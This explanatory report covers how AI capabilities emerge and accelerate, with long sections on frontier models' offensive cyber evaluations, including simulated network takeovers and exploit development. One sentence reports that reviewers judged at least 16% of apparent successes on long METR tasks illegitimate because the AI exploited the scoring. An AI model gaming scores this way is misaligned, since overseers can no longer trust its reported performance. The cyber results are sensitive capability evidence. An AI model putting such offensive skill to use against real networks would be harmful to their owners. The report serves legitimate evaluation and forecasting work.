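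Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to work out which three of 100 random bits mattered and whether their sum was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the total loss fell along a power law.

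The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the quantization model if most tokens depend on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also used the smallest Pythia model to sort 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2, compared with a predicted 1.08. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

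The original version treats skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added prerequisites. In their version, the time it takes to learn a skill is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{difficulty, given the skills already learned}}{\text{share of examples that need the skill}}.$$

Computing $x^8$ is hard to learn from scratch, but easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times. In an experiment with 64 artificial tasks, the network learned each one abruptly, while the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in loss on a typical task. It generally learned more frequent tasks earlier. In another experiment, each task combined a part of its own with a part shared by others, and the loss on one such task fell in two steps, one for each part. If dangerous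 skills share prerequisites in this way, a model could become able to learn several of them soon after it learns the missing prerequisite.

### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers can look for sudden learning by testing checkpoints from a single training run. The best-known case is *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. If a text contains "Vernon Dursley" and later "Vernon", a model with this ability predicts "Dursley". Language models do this with *attention heads*, components that select which earlier tokens to use. One head links each token to the one before it, and a head in a later layer uses these links to find what followed the current token when it last appeared.

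*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed. Before the change, having more context reduced the models' loss by less than 0.15. Afterwards, it reduced the loss by about 0.4, regardless of model size.

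Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar changes in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump. The researchers then imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the one before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the task required.

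These tests covered simple skills in small models, and each used a single prompt. They show that abrupt learning happens, but not how much of a frontier model's ability develops this way.

### Identical runs with different results

Training begins with random weights, which a program generates from a number called the *random seed*. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten runs with different seeds for each of the five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while at 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

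Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation by training small models from hundreds of random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a series with only one model at each size could show a similar jump. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

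The smallest models never succeeded. Success became possible quite suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well before it became likely. Some such thresholds are strict. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that no model below a certain number of layers can solve, and presents it as a counterexample to the claim that emergence is only an effect of how models are scored.

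Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the finished 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replaced part of it with random weights, and trained it further with 80 different seeds for each mix of training data. When 5% of the data consisted of MMLU questions, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. A model three times as large succeeded in every run at 10%. The skill was modest, since the runs differed mostly in whether the model gave a valid multiple-choice answer at all.

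A developer normally trains only one frontier model per generation. Suppose the chance that a run acquires some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% over four generations. The chance rises smoothly, but the developer sees only four results, perhaps two failures followed by two successes, and could not have known in advance when the skill would appear. A failed test is also weaker evidence about the next model than it seems, because the same training with a different random seed might have produced a model that passed. Nobody has shown how large this effect of chance is at the frontier.

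### Predicting a skill before it appears

Michaud and colleagues suggest using the quantization model to forecast when a skill will appear, by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. It is hard to see how to make that estimate for a skill as complex as breaking into a network. Researchers have had more success with signals that change before the final score does.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each token of worked solutions by stronger models. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps when given the ones before them. The researchers computed 80 statistics of this kind, such as how often the next token was among the model's top five guesses, and chose the one that had extrapolated best so far. Using checkpoints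 from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

The new method's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. It was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided the largest misses. Patel and colleagues tested it on a single training run and fairly easy multiple-choice questions, not on agents, which are more relevant to most dangerous abilities.

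Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, attempted the harder task of predicting when an abrupt change would occur in each individual run. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models, identical except for the seed, on an artificial language. All of them learned induction, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. As a warning sign, Howe used the moment when the head that links each token to the previous one began to form. To test for false alarms, Howe used another 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

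The warning sign appeared in the 30 models in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It came a median of 975 steps in advance, about 15% of the way through the run. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe used half of the runs to set the width of a forecast window, and the other 15 all learned induction within their predicted 300-step windows. There were no false alarms. The forecasts were clearly better than guessing the middle of the range for every run, which would have been wrong by up to 875 steps, but the runs did not differ very much to begin with.

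Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new kinds of runs. It was right for all 10 wider models with less repetition in their training text, and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, more than doubled the time between the warning and induction. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a rule that induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning. The new rule was right for all five models in another blind test.

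The warning sign also gave a false alarm for every model in one setting. Howe designed a language in which linking each token to the previous one was useful in itself, and used it to train ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring early signs of the behaviour as well as the internal signal removed these false alarms, and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in the runs that did learn induction.

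Howe states that the method has not been shown to work on frontier models. It needs a known precursor inside the model, and for most abilities of concern nobody has found one. It also needs comparison runs that cannot learn the ability, but a frontier developer has only a single run. Changes to the training recipe can upset the timing, as the learning-rate experiment showed. A forecast for pretraining also covers only part of how a modern model acquires its abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

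## Reasoning models: a new training method and a faster trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*. Before answering, these models write out their working at length, and can try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. OpenAI trained them to do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Other developers soon adopted it.

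Reasoning also made results depend more on how much computing power is used to run the model. A model that solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, and can recognise a correct solution, will find one 89% of the time if it makes ten attempts. The benefit can continue up to very large token budgets. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that results on its simulated network attacks would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens per attempt, and that recent models gain the most from large budgets.

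### One scale for many benchmarks

To see whether progress sped up, researchers need a measure that covers both old and new models. Single benchmarks rarely do, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that model $m$ scores

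$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers then chose the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can therefore be compared even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark, provided that other models link the two sets of tests.

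The fit did not use release dates, but the capability of frontier models rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 4$, a year of progress at this rate would raise the best score from 50% to 90%. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year.

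### A small jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI, the research group where three of the scale's creators work, publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the frontier of reasoning models and another to that of earlier, non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

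The two lines are also 4.7 points apart in September 2024, so there was a jump as well as a change of slope. At the old rate, 4.7 points is about nine months of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extrapolated old trend. Only about a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the change of slope. In AI Impacts' historical survey, changes in the rate of progress also often coincided with jumps.

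The jump would have been hard to recognise at the time. Even when fitted with hindsight, the old trend implies a 90% range of about 127 to 138 for a new frontier model in mid-September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6, which is within that range. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the range's upper limit of 139. Non-reasoning models stayed near their old trend. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored only one point more than o1-mini had five months earlier.

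Some analyses date the change to before the first reasoning model. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, with a 90% interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break that April, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But both studies fitted a continuous line with one bend, which cannot show a jump. If capabilities jumped in September and then grew at a faster rate, the best-fitting line would start rising faster before September to reach the new level. The two separate lines in Epoch AI's later analysis cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so the April break and the September jump may well be the same event.

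Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, including straight lines, exponentials and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Separate lines did best overall on the general index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics tests. They showed a jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. More computing at the time of use, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning also arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

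### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon grows exponentially, so a change of slope appears as a change in doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the series with more long tasks and gave these doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Updated tasks | Growth per year, updated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
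| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

None of these periods separates progress before reasoning models from progress after them, because each begins before September 2024. A line fitted across a jump is also steeper than the trend on either side, which may partly explain the 89 days. AISI avoided this problem by starting at o1-preview. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or 4.0 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. METR's original estimate, based mostly on earlier models, was about seven months. The doubling time therefore seems to have shortened, though the original estimate includes a few early reasoning models and uses a different success rate.

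On the updated tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023) to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October 2026 showed a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). METR had first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before correcting a statistical mistake.

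The trend is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. The update lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

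### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Reasoning models might suggest that AI advances mainly through occasional big ideas. One way to examine this is to measure *algorithmic progress*, which means getting the same capability from less training compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.3 units a year, which is just over half of the total progress of 0.55. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

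$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

This estimate is very uncertain. The central figures for the three generations vary from 4 to 20, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

A sixfold yearly gain could come from one big idea or from nineteen changes that each improve efficiency by 10%. The yearly average is the same in both cases, but it helps show how large the reasoning jump was. That jump of 4.7 index points is about 0.2 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. With their average $k$, this is equivalent to roughly three times as much training compute, or about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Even this probably overstates the improvement in algorithms, since reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. The most prominent change of recent years was therefore fairly modest at first compared with the steady flow of other improvements.

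The benefit of an idea can also grow with scale. Suppose a new method raises $k$ from 0.15 to 0.18 and makes no difference in a small experiment. With a thousand times as much compute, the method helps as much as a further fourfold increase in compute would, and with a million times as much, it helps as much as a sixteenfold increase. Researchers who tested it only at small scale would dismiss it. If developers adopted it and then built larger models every year, this single change would look like a series of steady improvements. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect, so they assumed that gains do not depend on scale.

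For this reason, a smooth capability curve is only weak evidence that many small ideas are responsible. To count the large ideas, researchers would need to remove individual changes from a modern training recipe and measure the loss at several scales. The transition to reasoning models seems to be a mixture. The first models brought a small jump, and developers then spent two years extending the method while also making many other improvements. The index cannot separate the effects of the two.

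### Whether the faster trend will last

Part of the acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute on a promising method can quickly increase that tenfold, but once the method takes half the compute, its use can grow little faster than the total. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, the estimate was between 10% and 100%. If those estimates are right, much of the room to scale up reinforcement learning quickly was gone by mid-2025.

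The general index had not clearly slowed by October 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data set a record between 9 June and 1 September, when the best score was about 2.5 points below the trend line Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June. That line projected a score of about 167 for late October, with a 90% range of 164 to 173. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The summer without records was therefore not a sign of a lasting slowdown. The argument about budgets could still be right, since other improvements may have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning.

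### What the averages hide

All these trends are based on few models. Epoch AI's two lines use 13 reasoning models and 10 others, and METR's updated series includes 11 models that were at the frontier when they came out. Small samples make false alarms likely. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it detected one 38% of the time. On real data, it measured an acceleration of 1.95 times, just under their detection threshold of two. The case for a real acceleration is strong mainly because several measures show it and it continued for two years, but those measures share many models and kinds of task.

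METR is also running out of tests that are hard enough, as its warning about horizons above 16 hours shows. As of its last update in May 2026, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because the AI had exploited the scoring.

A single overall score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

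The acceleration may be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found it on three measures that consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. On a fourth, WeirdML, progress continued along a straight line. In WeirdML, a model must write machine-learning code for unusual problems in at most five attempts, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. Models also still have difficulty with work that has no simple check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

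Particular skills can also improve much faster than the average. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On its current trend, the general index rises by only about seven points in six months. A run ends at the first lost fight, so modest gains in each fight can greatly raise the share of completed runs, as in other tasks with many steps.

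## Cyberoffense: gains on single tasks and on whole attacks

Since 2023, AISI has tested how well frontier models can break into computer systems. In early 2024, the best could barely complete beginner-level exercises. By late 2026, two models could take over a well-secured simulated company network in every completed attempt.

Evaluators use two main kinds of test. In a *capture-the-flag challenge*, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single target, then retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. This tests whether the model has a particular skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many computers that the model has to attack from beginning to end, which tests whether it can combine many skills without getting stuck.

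### Time horizons on single tasks

AISI's suite of single tasks ranges from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It then calculated time horizons much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

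In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth per year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Such a large change in three months is a little worrying, but leaving out any single model only moves the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Errors in the human times are harder to rule out, especially for the longest tasks, few of which AISI has timed.

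Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models' success rates stayed above 80% even on the longest tasks, so estimates of their horizons depend on how steeply success would drop on longer ones, and AISI had none to test them on. AISI also could not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

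The token limit has a large effect on these figures. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep old and new results comparable and partly because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The horizons therefore understate what a model can do with more tokens.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, gives an idea of how much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. With 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. With 10 million, it had one of 10.5 hours. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth as much as

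$$5.7 \times \log_2 \frac{10.5}{3.1} \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress.

Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. Its doubling time for recent years is somewhat longer than AISI's 4.7 months, but it also covers the months of 2024 before reasoning models appeared and uses a different success rate. Both studies found that progress had sped up. They used different tasks and experts, but they are not fully independent because they tested some of the same models.

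### Whole attacks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. The network is deliberately vulnerable, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts in a real company.

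AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, about 40% more, and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. The improvement therefore looks larger when measured by completed attacks than by steps.

Most of the improvement in the average came from the three successful runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview had been somewhat more reliable at every step, its failed runs would probably have got further. It looks more as if a few runs got past a difficult part of the attack and then finished. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but other models also seem to get stuck at particular points. The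 open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so we can learn little from this result about its ability to attack the industrial part.

A few weeks later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. This one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

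AISI concluded that its assessment of frontier capabilities can change noticeably without a new model release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that the stronger checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave selected organisations on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore seem to come from a weaker model than the one already in use outside Anthropic.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

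Near-perfect scores make it hard to measure the April 2026 jump on any single test. Epoch AI addressed this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

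Neither is close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard of ten years. But if AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is a fair guide to the same kind of progress, a model that arrives seven months early has a time horizon almost three times as long as expected. An organisation that had planned its defences around the trend would have had seven fewer months to prepare.

All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain this jump, because two of the index's measures give partial credit. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump, awards up to 16 points for each real flaw in a browser component, depending on how much control over the program the model gains. The index also scores AISI's ranges by the average number of steps completed.

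People disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because they were discussing different versions of it. Some early comparisons used a checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the models looked equal. The gap became visible when harder benchmarks appeared.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The Cyber-ECI mostly measures the ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear leap in exploiting flaws but is much less sure that it is a leap in finding them, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to separate the best models.

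Skill at exploiting flaws matters even when developers already know about them, because users take time to install repairs. Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, describes one such case in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It began a run 55 minutes after developers added a repair to their software's code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detected the change and produced a working exploit about four hours later. The repair reached users four days after that.

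The most striking evidence on finding flaws is the number that companies reported. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that wanted to secure their own software, through Project Glasswing. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free usage to the programme. The number of flaws found depends on both ability and effort, and both rose at once, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

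The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could separate the two a little better. Their code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and they had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced than the earlier tools at finding problems. This is good evidence that earlier AI tools were already strong, but weak evidence about the size of Mythos Preview's advantage, because code searched so thoroughly may have few flaws left to find.

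The start-up AISLE likewise claims that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic chose to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw when told where to look is easier than finding it unaided. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though it said the model had found no entirely new types of flaw.

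Epoch AI thinks the practical improvement is probably that people have less work to do. A model that can exploit a flaw can also check that the flaw is real, so it raises fewer false alarms, and it is better at judging which flaws are serious. If people have to examine every report, halving the time each one takes lets the same team process twice as many, even if the model is no better at finding flaws.

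### A range without a planted route

AISI deliberately left a way through the network in The Last Ones, but not in its next major range, Zero Energy. This range simulates a company that does secret commercial research, with separate parts for the main business, the administrators and the researchers. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI gave the models only the goal of controlling the research network, and they had to find out for themselves whether a route existed.

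AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, all with safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

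*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) cites run times and costs from AISI's technical report. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a 61% drop in cost. Time and cost can therefore still show progress after a range has become too easy and the success rate has reached 100%.

The token budget matters here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows for a single task. Under the single-task limit, it would almost certainly have failed as consistently as GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

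Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had to turn off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The models effectively started with a foothold in the network, so the test measures their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get into one. AISI will test the two separately in the next version.

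In other ways, the range may have been harder to attack than a real network. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, all of which can give attackers a way in. AISI describes the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

### The same two models on other tests

On Zero Energy, one model never succeeds and a model from two months later always does. Other tests of the same two models show smaller improvements. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real, current software and devices, again with no planted flaws, and groups its challenges by how hard Irregular expects them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attack scenarios that a model must complete from start to finish, and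 tests models on short tasks that include avoiding detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on turning known flaws into working exploits.

The last column of the table shows how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from one model to the next. Odds are fairer to compare than percentages because, on the scale of Ho and colleagues, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor whether a model starts at 5% or 50%, provided the tests are equally steep.

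| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | Undefined |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| ExploitGym (known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
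| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39% | 11 |

Irregular's difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Differences of a few points between two models also mean little. In an earlier test on a smaller version of FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, compared with 15% in the later test. It scored 56% for avoiding detection in that earlier test, higher than GPT-6 Astra's later 52%.

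The first exploit benchmark uses older flaws, which have often been discussed in public. Models may have been trained on those discussions, which raises the scores of weaker models too. To avoid this, OpenAI built the second benchmark from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed on the second benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than a third of the time. An evaluator who used only the first benchmark would have seen a moderate improvement.

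### What kind of jump this was

Much of the contrast between Zero Energy and FrontierCyber comes from how the tests work. Zero Energy is a single target, so every run faces nearly the same obstacles, and a model good enough to overcome them will usually do so. FrontierCyber has 226 targets of very different difficulty, so a better model passes some more of them and the total rises gradually. If AISI had built 226 networks like Zero Energy, some a little easier and some a little harder, the share solved by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might well have looked like Irregular's results.

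The small number of runs also exaggerates the contrast. A model that succeeds 76% of the time would win 11 times in a row in about one series out of 20. Assuming AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 12 times, a model that succeeds 22% of the time would fail every run about as often. Going from 22% to 76% multiplies the odds of success by about 11, which is no more than the improvement on recent flaws. The true difference on Zero Energy may be larger, but these results don't show that it is. Modest gains at each step also compound over an attack with many steps.

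The jump was still real. On most of the tests in the table, the odds of success at least doubled within about two months, and several of those tests have dozens or hundreds of separate tasks. Irregular had found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which came out three months earlier, and the most serious flaws Sol found were ones that GPT-5.5 had also found. OpenAI's models thus improved little from April to July and then a great deal by September. This is progress in jumps, even if each jump is worth months of progress rather than decades.

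The jump looks smaller when the comparison includes other companies' models. Epoch AI's figures for CyScenarioBench give 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, released in June. GPT-6 Astra's 59% is still a large step up from 36.7%, but it multiplies the odds by 2.5 rather than the 3.9 in the table. Thesis9 also notes that OpenAI's Sol models are a cheaper line than Astra, so part of the gap may come from the difference between product lines rather than two months of progress. AISI had tested no models from other companies on Zero Energy by December, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra was the first model that could solve it.

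The way the models work may also have changed. According to AISI, the two Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. If solving a network without a planted route requires this ability, a model that lacks it will fail however good its other skills are. Zero Energy would then be a case where one missing component holds back the whole attack. The evidence for this is thin, because earlier ranges may not have called for research, since a model does not need to experiment when a route has been planted for it.

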